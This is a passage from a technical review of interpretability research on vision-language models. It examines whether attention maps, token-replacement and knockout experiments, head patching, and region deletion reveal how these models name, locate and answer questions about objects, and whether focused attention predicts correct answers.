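They then shuffled the tokens within the object's outline. LLaVA-1.5-7B's box score stayed at 35.3, and the 13B version's fell only from 47.0 to 45.2. They concluded that the decoder uses the object's tokens as a "container" and bases the box on its outer limits, largely regardless of how the parts inside are arranged.

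InternVL's result does not fit this well. Its box score fell from 72.6 to 37.7, although the paper describes the overall effect of shuffling as slight. Shuffling all the image tokens reduced the score much further, though, to 4.7. The arrangement of parts seems to matter in InternVL but hardly at all in LLaVA.

Shuffling image tokens barely affected naming in any model. Shuffling all of them slightly increased LLaVA-1.5-7B's naming accuracy, from 58.1 to 62.4 percent. This is direct evidence that a decoder can name an object without information about where its patches belong in the image.

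### Blocking attention to the object

Token replacement shows that the object's tokens matter, but not which layers of the decoder use them. To find out, Neo and colleagues used the same 100 open questions and blocked attention from the final position to the object's tokens and their neighbours, in one range of about ten layers at a time. Scores are relative to the unmodified model, so 1.00 means no effect.

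| Layers blocked | To the object and adjacent tokens | To all other image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5–14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21–31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Blocking the object had the largest effect in layers 15 to 24. Neo and colleagues took this as evidence that the final position draws on the object directly in the middle-to-late layers. They attributed the early drop from blocking the other image tokens to the model gathering context, but the drop could also come from disturbed weights, as in Fan and colleagues' test of the first layers.

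The knockout blocked only the direct route to the final position. Information about the object could still have reached that position through the question, and tokens farther from the object might also have contained information about it. The score of 0.67 therefore does not show that two thirds of the answers were independent of the object.

On the same open questions, replacing the tokens for the object and its neighbours made 86.7 percent of the correct answers wrong, while blocking the final position's attention to those tokens made about 33 percent wrong. At least half of the correct answers therefore depended on the tokens but stayed correct when information from them could reach the final position only by other routes.

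Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked more of these routes by preventing every position after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. In the LLaVA models, this impaired naming most in the early-to-middle layers and had little effect in later layers. In InternVL, it impaired naming most in the middle-to-late layers. Blocking a single layer barely affected naming in any model, so the decoder seems to collect information about the object over several layers.

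### Finding the heads that transfer the information

Knocking out whole layers can't show which attention heads matter, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested heads individually. They ran each model on 50 photographs and on copies in which they had replaced the object with background. They then took a single head's output from the run on the original photograph and inserted it into the run on the edited copy, at the positions of the prompt.

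They measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct answer. The mediation fraction is the share of the difference between the two runs that the inserted head makes up:

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{source}}}$$

$P_{\text{source}}$ is the perplexity with the object, $P_{\text{base}}$ is the perplexity without it, and $P_{\text{patched}}$ is the perplexity after the insertion. If these are 1.5, 9 and 6, the insertion lowers perplexity by 3 of the 7.5 points between $P_{\text{base}}$ and $P_{\text{source}}$, so the head's mediation fraction is 0.4.

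Only a few heads had a large effect, most of them in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL. The paper calls the first range "early-mid" and the second "mid-late", but the two overlap in relative depth. They correspond to about 34 to 50 percent of the depth of LLaVA-1.5-7B and 44 to 61 percent of the depth of InternVL, which has 36 layers. Kang and colleagues used attention maps alone to find localisation heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and their two best heads are in the 14th layer, which is within the LLaVA range.

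The paper describes the main heads for naming and for drawing boxes as largely distinct. Only two of the top ten heads were the same for both tasks in LLaVA, and only one in InternVL. However, the overlap is substantial among the top 50 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the two tasks shared 20. Two random sets of 50 from 1,024 heads would share two or three.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested whether the models need these heads by switching off more and more of them, starting with the most important. The box score fell much faster than when they switched off heads with mediation fractions near zero. Switching off the naming heads also reduced the box score considerably. They infer that the model first identifies an object and then locates it. But some heads are on both lists, so switching off the naming heads also switches off some of the box heads, which is a simpler explanation for the drop.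 Switching off only the naming heads that are not also box heads would be a better test.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

Information about the dog can reach the final position directly or through the words of the question. In earlier knockout studies, Neo and colleagues found evidence for the direct route, while Zhang, Yadav and colleagues concluded that the information passes through the question. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both routes and that a knockout can make a model switch from one to the other.

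They swapped hidden states between two images with the same question but different answers. The restoration score measures how far a swap moves the model towards the second image's answer:

$$\text{Restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{swap}} - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}$$

Each term is the probability the model gives to the second image's correct answer: $p_1$ when it receives the first image, $p_2$ when it receives the second, and $p_{\text{swap}}$ when it receives the first with hidden states swapped in from the second. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.02 for a dog photograph and 0.90 for a cat photograph. If swapping in hidden states from the cat photograph raises the probability for the dog photograph to 0.80, the score is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.89.

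The group tested three tasks, with drawings of coloured shapes and with photographs. The models had to identify an object, locate it in the image, or describe its position relative to another object. The table shows two experiments with Qwen3-VL-4B. In the first, the researchers took the question tokens' hidden states from the second image at every layer and counted how often the answer followed them. In the second, they blocked one of the routes at every layer and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

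| Task | Images | Answers that follow the swapped question tokens (%) | Final position cannot attend to the image | Question tokens cannot attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the object | Shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Identify the object | Photographs | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Position in the image | Shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position in the image | Photographs | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 |
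| Position relative to another object | Shapes | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Position relative to another object | Photographs | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 |

When Qwen3-VL-4B identified objects, its answers almost always followed the image tokens rather than the swapped question tokens. By this measure, it uses the direct route, in which the final position attends to the image. Yet blocking that route did not reduce its accuracy. If the researchers had run only this knockout, they would have concluded that this attention was irrelevant.

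Another experiment tested whether the model could identify an object without the direct route. The researchers gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question tokens' hidden states from a run on the real photograph. The model still identified the object in 81.9 percent of cases, so the question tokens contain enough information to name it, even though the model follows the image tokens when the two conflict.

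The prompt format also affects which tokens influence object identification. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question tokens began to influence identification in several layers. Paraphrasing the question without listing answers did not have this effect. A result about how the model recognises objects may therefore apply to only one prompt format.

Another limitation of the swap is that it shows only which route determines the answer when the two conflict. The question tokens have hidden states from a cat photograph, while the image tokens have hidden states from a dog photograph. In an ordinary run on the dog photograph, both routes would contain "dog", and both might contribute to the answer.

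One result for LLaVA-1.5-7B conflicts with the general account. Salazar and colleagues report that the model follows the same overall pattern and identifies objects through the direct route. But when they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, its accuracy at identifying shapes fell from 100 to 24.5 percent, the same as without an image. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. Either shape information has to pass through the question tokens in LLaVA, or the knockout disrupted those tokens in some other way. Redirecting their attention to a single image token, as Fan and colleagues did, instead of blocking it would help distinguish these explanations.

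### Deleting regions of the image

Region deletion is a convenient test for any kind of map because it requires only the image and the answer, whereas token replacement and swaps require access to the model's internals. If a map marks what the answer depended on, deleting the image region where the map is brightest should change the answer more often than deleting a random region.

*AnswerMap* (2026) uses this test to compare attention with a new kind of map that does not use attention at all. The method cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands and shows the model each band alone. It asks whether the thing in the query is present and records the probability of "yes". The value of a grid cell is the product of the probabilities for its row and its column:

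$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Suppose the dog is in row 3 and column 2 of a 4 by 4 grid, with "yes" probabilities of 0.9 for that row and 0.8 for that column. The cell's value is their product, 0.72. If all other bands have a probability of 0.1, the other cells in row 3 get 0.09. An 8 by 8 map has 64 cells but takes 16 questions, one for each row and column. But a second dog in row 1 and column 4 would also brighten the cells where row 1 crosses column 2 and row 3 crosses column 4, although neither contains a dog.

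The paper applies two tests. In the agreement test, the model points at the object, and an AUC measures how highly the map ranks the cell that contains this point. This AUC is like the evidence AUROC, with this one cell in place of the object. The deletion test greys out the eight cells of an 8 by 8 grid where the map is brightest and counts how many correct answers change.

The results below are for Qwen3-VL-4B. Occlusion greys out one cell at a time and measures the effect on the answer.

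| Map | Agreement AUC (RefCOCOg) | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 0.82 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 0.66 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.38 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.46 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

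The "best" attention layer, layer 15, oddly has a lower AUC than the last layer. The researchers chose it by comparing every decoder layer's map with the model's own point on 200 RefCOCOg examples, but they do not name the measure they used. It was probably the correlation between the coordinates of the map's average position and those of the point, because layer 15 is clearly better than the last layer on that measure (0.224 compared with −0.036) and no better on the other three reported.

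If so, attention at another layer of this model could have a higher AUC than the 0.38 at layer 15. The paper attributes the low score to attention sinks, but a few tokens with very high attention can barely change a measure based on ranks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention at the selected layer reached an AUC of 0.63, higher than any other competing map for that model. The finding that attention agrees with the model's pointing less than chance therefore does not hold even for a larger model of the same family.

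Agreement between the model's answers to the band questions and its pointing is also weaker evidence than deletion, because both tasks explicitly ask where something is. If the two match, the model gives consistent answers about location, but its answer to another question might not depend on that location.

In the deletion test, removing the regions selected by attention changed 18.8 percent of answers on TextVQA, compared with 8.2 percent for random regions. On GQA, it changed 3.0 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for random regions, a difference of at most 12 answers because the test used no more than 800 questions. The paper also reports a second random control, which removes only regions that none of the maps selected and changed 2.7 percent of GQA answers. This control is easier to beat because it leaves out the places most likely to matter.

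The comparison shows only that, in Qwen3-VL-4B, the regions marked by this layer's averaged attention matter much less than those marked by *AnswerMap*. The paper says that attention fails both tests, but it reports attention's deletion results only for this model. For the other three models, it compares its own map with occlusion and random regions, and occlusion performs nearly as well as the map in all three. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, deleting the map's region changed 51.1 percent of answers, compared with 50.3 percent for occlusion.

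A useful map should also help with practical tasks. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-4B an enlarged crop of the image region where its map was brightest, the model corrected half of its 42 wrong answers on a TextVQA sample. A random crop corrected 38 percent, so much of this benefit came from answering again with an extra image. The crops differed more in their effect on overall accuracy, which rose from 91.6 to 92.4 percent with the map's crop and fell to 89.0 percent with the random one.

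Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion about attention. For each token of the answer, they combine the model's attention over all heads and layers into one map. They report that a deletion metric confirms that these maps are faithful on charts and other data visualisations.

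The two findings are compatible. Hutchinson and colleagues combine all layers, while *AnswerMap* uses one layer at a time or rollout. Attention also beat random deletion on TextVQA, where the answer is often a word at a particular place. For charts, random deletion is a weak control because the information is concentrated in a few marks on an empty background, so a map that simply favoured ink over blank space would beat random regions. A stricter control would delete other marks of the same size, such as the bar next to the relevant one.

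### Why an unchanged answer proves little

InternVL receives a reduced version of the whole photograph and several detailed crops, so most objects appear twice. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's tokens, naming accuracy fell by 9.5 points if they did so only in the reduced version, 6.6 points if only in the crops, and 50.1 points if in both. Testing either view alone would have greatly underestimated how much the model depends on the object, because the other view still showed it.

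A model can also store information in places where a researcher would not think to remove it. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models images of three items in a row or column and asked questions such as what colour the square to the left of another was. They tested whether the models store the order of the squares in the squares' own tokens.

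One experiment replaced the image tokens of the outer squares with tokens from another image, chosen so that the colours stayed the same and only the information about order changed. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Replacing the strips of background around the squares as well switched the answer to the square on the other side, because the encoder had spread the information about order across the background.

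Although this experiment is about the order of objects rather than their identity, it shows that the right region to remove does not always match an object's outline. In Neo and colleagues' test, also removing one ring of neighbouring tokens more than doubled the effect on descriptions.

A model can also compensate for missing information. Cui and colleagues removed information about the squares' order from the encoder's output. They took each square's tokens from an image showing only that square, in the centre, and the background tokens from an empty image. Accuracy dropped considerably but stayed above chance. Swapping only the squares' tokens now changed the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The decoder had apparently worked out the order itself and stored it in those tokens. A researcher who tested the model only in this condition could mistake this fallback for its usual method.

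Schaumlöffel and colleagues also conclude that the decoder reconstructs positions, but they consider this the normal process. They trained classifiers to predict each image token's exact place in the grid. Accuracy was high in the encoder's early layers, had largely vanished by its final layers, and rose again in the decoder. This seems to contradict Cui and colleagues' finding that the encoder is the main source of order information, but a token could lose its exact coordinates and still encode whether it is on the left or the right. The two groups also studied different models, so it is unclear how far they disagree.

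The opposite error is also possible, because an answer can change for reasons other than the loss of information. An average image token is an unusual input. Neo and colleagues chose it to keep the replacement tokens similar in vector length to real ones, but averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a vector shorter than their typical length. Grey squares are also rare in photographs, and a model may classify one as an object.

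*AnswerMap* identifies the TextVQA questions that Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly even with the whole image deleted. Although the model could answer these questions without the image, deleting the map's brightest region changed 22.0 percent of the answers, compared with 2.4 percent for random regions. Perhaps the rest of the photograph suggested a different answer once the relevant part was missing. The brightest region influenced the answers, but the changes do not show that the model needed it.

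Using several kinds of damage helps detect such effects. Blurring the regions changed 54.0 percent of all TextVQA answers and greying them out changed 53.4 percent, so the colour of the patches does not explain the main result. The type of damage mattered more in Salazar and colleagues' test with inserted question tokens. Qwen3-VL-4B identified 81.9 percent of the objects in photographs when the replacement image was random noise, but 91.7 percent when it was plain black or white. The noise apparently interfered with some answers, so the lower figure understates how much information the question tokens contain.

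## What focused attention says about concepts and answers

Deleting the region where an attention map is brightest tests whether one answer depended on that region. Evidence beyond the map is needed for each of three conclusions that people often draw when it narrows onto an object: that the model has a concept of the object, that the map explains the answer, and that the answer is probably correct.

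### A bus or something red?

Suppose a photograph shows a red bus and a blue car. At the text position that holds "bus", one attention head puts 70 percent of its image attention on the bus. A head that finds buses would produce this map, but so would one that responds to red things, the largest object or whatever is in the centre, so the map doesn't establish that the model has a concept of a bus. If many buses in the training photographs were red, the word "bus" could even produce a query that matches red patches.

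A researcher can separate some of these possibilities by varying colour and category independently. In the invented example below, each of four photographs contains one bus and one car, and the bus is always larger. The cells show the shares of the head's image attention on the bus and on the car. The rest goes to the background.

| Photograph | Category head (bus / car) | Colour head (bus / car) | Size head (bus / car) |
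|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus, blue car | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.70 / 0.10 |
| Red bus, red car | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.10 |
| Blue bus, red car | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.10 |
| Blue bus, blue car | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.70 / 0.10 |

All three heads have the same map for the first photograph. The third exposes the colour head, whose attention moves to the car. Two differences between average shares summarise the results:

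$$E_{\text{category}} = \bar{P}_{\text{bus}} - \bar{P}_{\text{car}}, \qquad E_{\text{colour}} = \bar{P}_{\text{red}} - \bar{P}_{\text{blue}}$$

The category head has a category effect of 0.60 and a colour effect of 0. The colour head has a category effect of 0 and a colour effect of 0.45.

The size head and the category head both score 0.60 and 0, so these photographs can't distinguish them. Telling them apart would require photographs with a distant bus and a car close to the camera. Even with only two values each, crossing category, colour, size and position requires 16 kinds of photograph.

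Raw attention shares also favour large objects. Veikherman and colleagues correct for this in their baseline attention measure by dividing the attention inside and outside the object's region by the size of each region, then scaling the result so that even attention gives 0.5. They compute the measure separately for the word that names the object, such as "car", and for a candidate attribute, such as "yellow". This nearly separates category from colour, but if the car is the only yellow thing in the photograph, both words should lead to the same patches.

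Varying the viewpoint, style and context of the images would rule out further shortcuts. A bus seen from the front lacks the long side with its row of windows, and a line drawing of a bus has no paint or reflections. A bus in a field and a street with no bus both test whether the head depends on the road. The images should also include trams and lorries, because a head that responds to any large vehicle would pass all the other tests.

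A head that passed all these tests would be evidence about the hidden states. The head computes its weights from queries and keys, so it could not pick out buses across all these photographs unless the keys contained something that buses share and trams lack. This would support the naming claim but would not show that the answer depends on what the head retrieves.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* reports that models attend equally strongly to real and hallucinated objects in the middle-to-late layers. Under the logit lens, the most attended regions decoded to the object's name when the object was real, but not when the model had hallucinated it.

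The paper distinguishes two causes of such hallucinations. Sometimes the attended region looks like the named object, and masking that region removes the hallucination. In other cases, the model names the object because it usually occurs with others in the scene, and masking the region first attended to does not remove the hallucination. An attention map could be equally focused in both cases, but the attended region explains the mistake only in the first.

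### The dispute over text models

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's output, mostly using models that classified text. In a typical model, a recurrent network processed a film review and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then computed a weighted sum of these vectors, and the model used that sum to predict whether the review was positive.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention Is Not Explanation*, found that attention weights generally correlated weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. Keeping the rest of the trained model fixed, they also often found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

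Attention can shift between words with little or no effect on the output when those words have similar values. Suppose three words have the values 2, 2 and 0, and the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 1.8. Swapping the first two weights moves the largest weight to the second word, but the sum is still 1.8. Similar vectors are common in recurrent networks because these networks spread information between neighbouring words. Image encoders spread information between patches in a comparable way, so attention could move from a dog's ear to its back without much effect on the answer.

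In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but often did not change the decision. When they removed weights from highest to lowest, they often had to remove a large share before the decision changed. Ranking the weights by gradients as well as size tended to change it sooner. They concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily.

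In *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text. No trained model had produced those weights, so they were weak evidence of what a model could have learned. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They then tested both sets of weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped this network more than the alternative ones did, which suggests that they contained information about which words mattered.

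They also found that on some datasets a model with equal weights on all words did almost as well as one with learned attention. The attention map could hardly explain the predictions on those datasets, because the task did not need attention. They argued more broadly that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. Attention may give a plausible account of a prediction even where other accounts would fit equally well.

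### Replacing attention with noise

In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the 2019 tests. They replaced the attention scores in selected decoder heads and layers with attention maps from the image encoder, a measure of how much detail each patch contains, or Gaussian noise. They kept the causal mask and did not retrain the models.

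Noise is the most striking case. The table shows accuracy on VMCBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. The selected heads are a middle band when heads are ranked by how much they attend to text.

| Model | Layers changed | Selected heads | Unmodified | Noise in selected heads | Noise in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1–27 | 30% | 74.3 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
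| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18–23 | 60% | 48.7 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21–27 | 30% | 66.8 | 67.8 | 30.1 |

Accuracy rose slightly in all three models with noise in the selected heads. Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the attention computation is redundant. If random weights work as well as the learned ones in these heads, attention maps of the learned weights are unlikely to show why the model answered as it did.

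But the conclusion is limited, because adding noise to every head of the same layers cut LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by more than half (last column). Xi and colleagues also chose the heads and layers by comparing results on VMCBench, so the small gains on that benchmark may partly come from selection. Accuracy on the other six benchmarks was mostly unchanged or slightly higher, which supports the claim that the selected heads are dispensable.

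Xi and colleagues may also have left out the heads that locate objects. They tested separate bands covering up to 90 percent of the ranking, but didn't separately test the remaining tenth, which attends least to text. Kang and colleagues' localisation heads are rare and attend strongly to the image, so many of them could be in that tenth. Replacing only those heads with noise would be a more direct test.

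The effect of noise also depended on the layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding noise to the selected heads reduced accuracy from 48.7 to 36.3 percent in layers 2 to 7, to 40.3 percent in layers 6 to 11 and to 46.9 percent in layers 12 to 17. It did not reduce accuracy in layers 18 to 23 or later. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that the model relies less on the image in its later layers. The drops in the early layers are harder to interpret because the noise also disrupted attention between words.

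Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. For example, noise could correct 50 answers and spoil 50 others. Counting the changed answers would show how much the answers depended on the replaced weights.

A layer's attention map may also miss much of the computation that forms a concept, judging by another result in the same paper. In 15 models, Xi and colleagues measured how much each component's output changed the overall structure of the hidden states. Their measure adds the change in the number of effective dimensions to the share of the result that lies outside the directions already in use. Attention scored 0.06, about the same as position encoding alone, while the feed-forward networks scored 0.21. The researchers infer that attention mainly rearranges information and that feed-forward networks add new features.

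That inference needs some care because the measure treats all positions together. Copying information about a dog from an image token to the final position might add no new direction, even though the model's answer may depend on that copy.

### An explanation for some images

Whether attention is faithful may depend on the image and the question. *AnswerMap* cites Song and colleagues' *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026) for the finding that faithfulness varies by input. In one common pattern, no attended region is necessary on its own. This could happen when several regions supply the same information, for example if a bus has its number on both the front and the side.

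An average deletion score would hide variation across questions. If attention marks the decisive region for half the questions and an irrelevant one for the rest, the average would suggest that attention maps are moderately faithful, which is true of neither group. It would be better to report the effect of deletion for each image, along with the effect of deleting several attended regions together.

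Conversely, the model may use tokens that the map leaves dark. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced which image tokens influenced the answer and found that highly influential ones often lay outside the target region. This held for larger models and for different ways of corrupting the tokens. It fits the evidence that encoders spread information into neighbouring patches and the background. A map that is bright only on the bus can therefore look like a complete explanation but miss some of the tokens that influenced the answer.

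### Does focus predict a correct answer?

Mann and colleagues tested the belief that a vision-language model is more trustworthy when its attention is concentrated. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The main analysis covered 3,090 items: 1,000 POPE questions about whether an object is present, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations.

For each answer, the researchers computed the spatial entropy of the attention map and the number of separate bright regions beyond the first, then correlated both with correctness, coded as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The correlation was 0.001 for the number of regions (95 percent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). These intervals rule out all but a very weak linear relationship in the pooled data.

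They also compared several ways of predicting whether an answer to a POPE question is correct.

| Predictor (AUROC on POPE) | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and number of regions | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Logit-lens margin of the correct answer | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
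| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The logit-lens margin is the score of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor, so computing it requires knowing the correct answer. The other predictors need no reference answer once any probes they use are trained, although sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computation as sampling one.

Focused attention might help with questions about objects but matter little for questions about whole scenes, so pooling the two could hide a relationship between focus and correct answers. Mann and colleagues found scattered attention in about 22 percent of LLaVA's correct cases. Most of these were questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, for which a diffuse map is appropriate. In about 15 percent of the failures they examined, attention still formed a single compact region on the relevant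 object.

The POPE results weaken this objection, since all POPE questions are about objects and the attention measures still performed at chance. But POPE includes questions about both present and absent objects. Focus on a real dog might accompany a correct "yes", while focus on a cat that resembles a dog might accompany an incorrect one. These effects could cancel out, so the correlation should be computed separately for present and absent objects.

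### Place, heads and sinks

Neither entropy nor the number of regions depends on where the attention lands, as Map B in the 16-patch example showed. Attention to the *right* region could therefore still be informative about correctness, even if entropy has zero correlation with it.

Xi and colleagues measured where in the image strong attention falls, using 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to POPE questions. They took all pairs of image tokens in which at least 10 percent of one token's attention went to the other. On average, 13.1 percent of these pairs included a token from the object's annotated box for correct answers, compared with 4.2 percent for incorrect ones.

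This difference may have other causes. Larger objects cover more tokens, so they are part of more pairs, and they are probably easier to recognise. Absent objects have no box, which would give them a share of zero. If the sample included questions about absent objects and these were more common among the errors, the gap would arise even if attention had no influence on correctness. Matching the two groups by object size and leaving out absent objects would address both problems.

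*VAttnPO* (2026) offers a way to take the location of attention into account without annotated boxes. It builds a reference map from a frozen model's attention while the model processes the correct answer, then measures how much the attention behind each newly generated token differs from that map. Shuffling the map's patches would provide a control, because the shuffled map has the same entropy but no longer marks the right location.

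A model can attend to the right region and still answer incorrectly, as in Liu and colleagues' cases of "seeing but not believing." *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which the model attends to the right region but gives the wrong attribute for it in the text. These cases rule out a perfect relationship between where a model attends and whether its answer is correct, but a moderate one remains possible.

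Mann and colleagues tested whether a trained classifier could get more information from attention than their two measures do. The first classifier used 11 features, including entropy, fragmentation and peakiness, and predicted correctness with 52 to 55 percent accuracy. It has the same weakness as the two measures because its features describe the shape of an attention map rather than where the attention falls relative to the object.

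The second classifier is a stronger test. It received the complete attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, a total of 18,432 numbers, and reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE, so attention does contain some information about correctness. Because the classifier received the weight of every patch, the remaining gap to 0.956 is not just due to entropy not measuring where attention falls.

Even this classifier had no input showing where the object was. It could learn that attention in the lower left often goes with correct answers, but not whether the dog was in the lower left of a given photograph. It also had little training data for its size, with about 19 million weights in its first layer alone and only 1,000 questions in the POPE set. It might do better with more examples or with the object's outline as an additional input.

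Averaging is another concern because the maps combine all heads in a layer and all positions in the answer. In the example images in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), the map averaged over all heads was concentrated on the right object, but leaving out 20 selected heads removed most of that concentration. A few heads can therefore be enough for an averaged map to show where an object is, although the map's entropy may depend mainly on the other heads.

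Mann and colleagues addressed this by keeping only the heads that contributed most to the answer's score. The best $R^2$, the share of variation in correctness that the attention features account for, was 0.008 for LLaVA, 0.007 for Qwen2-VL and 0.080 for PaliGemma. PaliGemma's $R^2$ corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which is weak but clearly different from zero if it holds on new data, although the paper describes all three results as near random.

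They do not report removing attention sinks, which could dominate both entropy and the number of regions. In one of their examples, PaliGemma wrongly answered "no" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, and they describe its attention as sharply focused on the dog. The map's entropy was 0.321, equivalent to only 1.4 equally weighted patches, and a sink could produce such a concentrated map as easily as attention to the dog could.

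The preference for image edges could also weaken the correlation between focus and correctness. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found disproportionate attention along the border in four newer models, using 1,800 image-question pairs. Like Mann and colleagues, it averaged attention over the generated tokens. If a border patch receives high attention whether the answer is right or wrong, it adds noise to any measure of focus.

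### The missing random mask

When Mann and colleagues masked the 30 percent of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma (p < 0.001 for both). They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting features, even though its shape doesn't predict whether an answer is correct.

That test compares the masked images with the originals. Without a control that masks a random 30 percent, we can't tell whether the attended patches mattered more than others. They report no such control. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), gives the same two figures, also without one. Neither figure shows what happened in Qwen2-VL.

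*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes the control in a test of its own model, which has a component for finding relevant regions. On V\*, accuracy was 83.8 percent with the full image. It fell by 6.1 points when random regions were masked and by 47.3 points when the same number of high-attention regions were masked, so attention did identify the important regions for that model. The 6.1 points can't serve as a baseline for LLaVA or PaliGemma, because V\* is about small objects that a random mask often misses. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B, attention beat random regions on one set of questions but not on another, which is a further reason to run the control on the model and questions being studied.

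### How strong is the evidence for hidden states?

Mann and colleagues recommend hidden-state probes over heat maps for judging whether to trust an answer. The contrast between 0.956 and 0.725 in LLaVA is strong evidence for this, but it depends on the probe. A linear probe on the last layer's hidden state reached only 0.620, worse than the classifier that used attention maps. They recommend layer 31 for LLaVA. If they count from 0, that is the last of the 32 layers, so the jump from 0.620 to 0.956 would have to come from the type of probe or its training.

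The companion paper adds to the uncertainty. It lists the same AUROCs for the three models (0.956, 0.738 and 0.971) on both POPE and LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions. Three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error. The probes did less well on other benchmarks. The AUROC for LLaVA was 0.745 on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, and 0.721 on TextVQA. For PaliGemma, the probability of the model's own answer was a better predictor than the probe on both.

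Mann and colleagues tested whether LLaVA uses what a probe detects by switching off the five neurons in layer 31 that mattered most to the probe. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5 to 52.5 percent, a net loss of four answers, while switching off five random neurons left accuracy unchanged. In PaliGemma, switching off the top ten neurons lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The hidden states may well contain better information about correctness than attention maps do, but the evidence that these neurons help the model answer correctly rests on very few questions.
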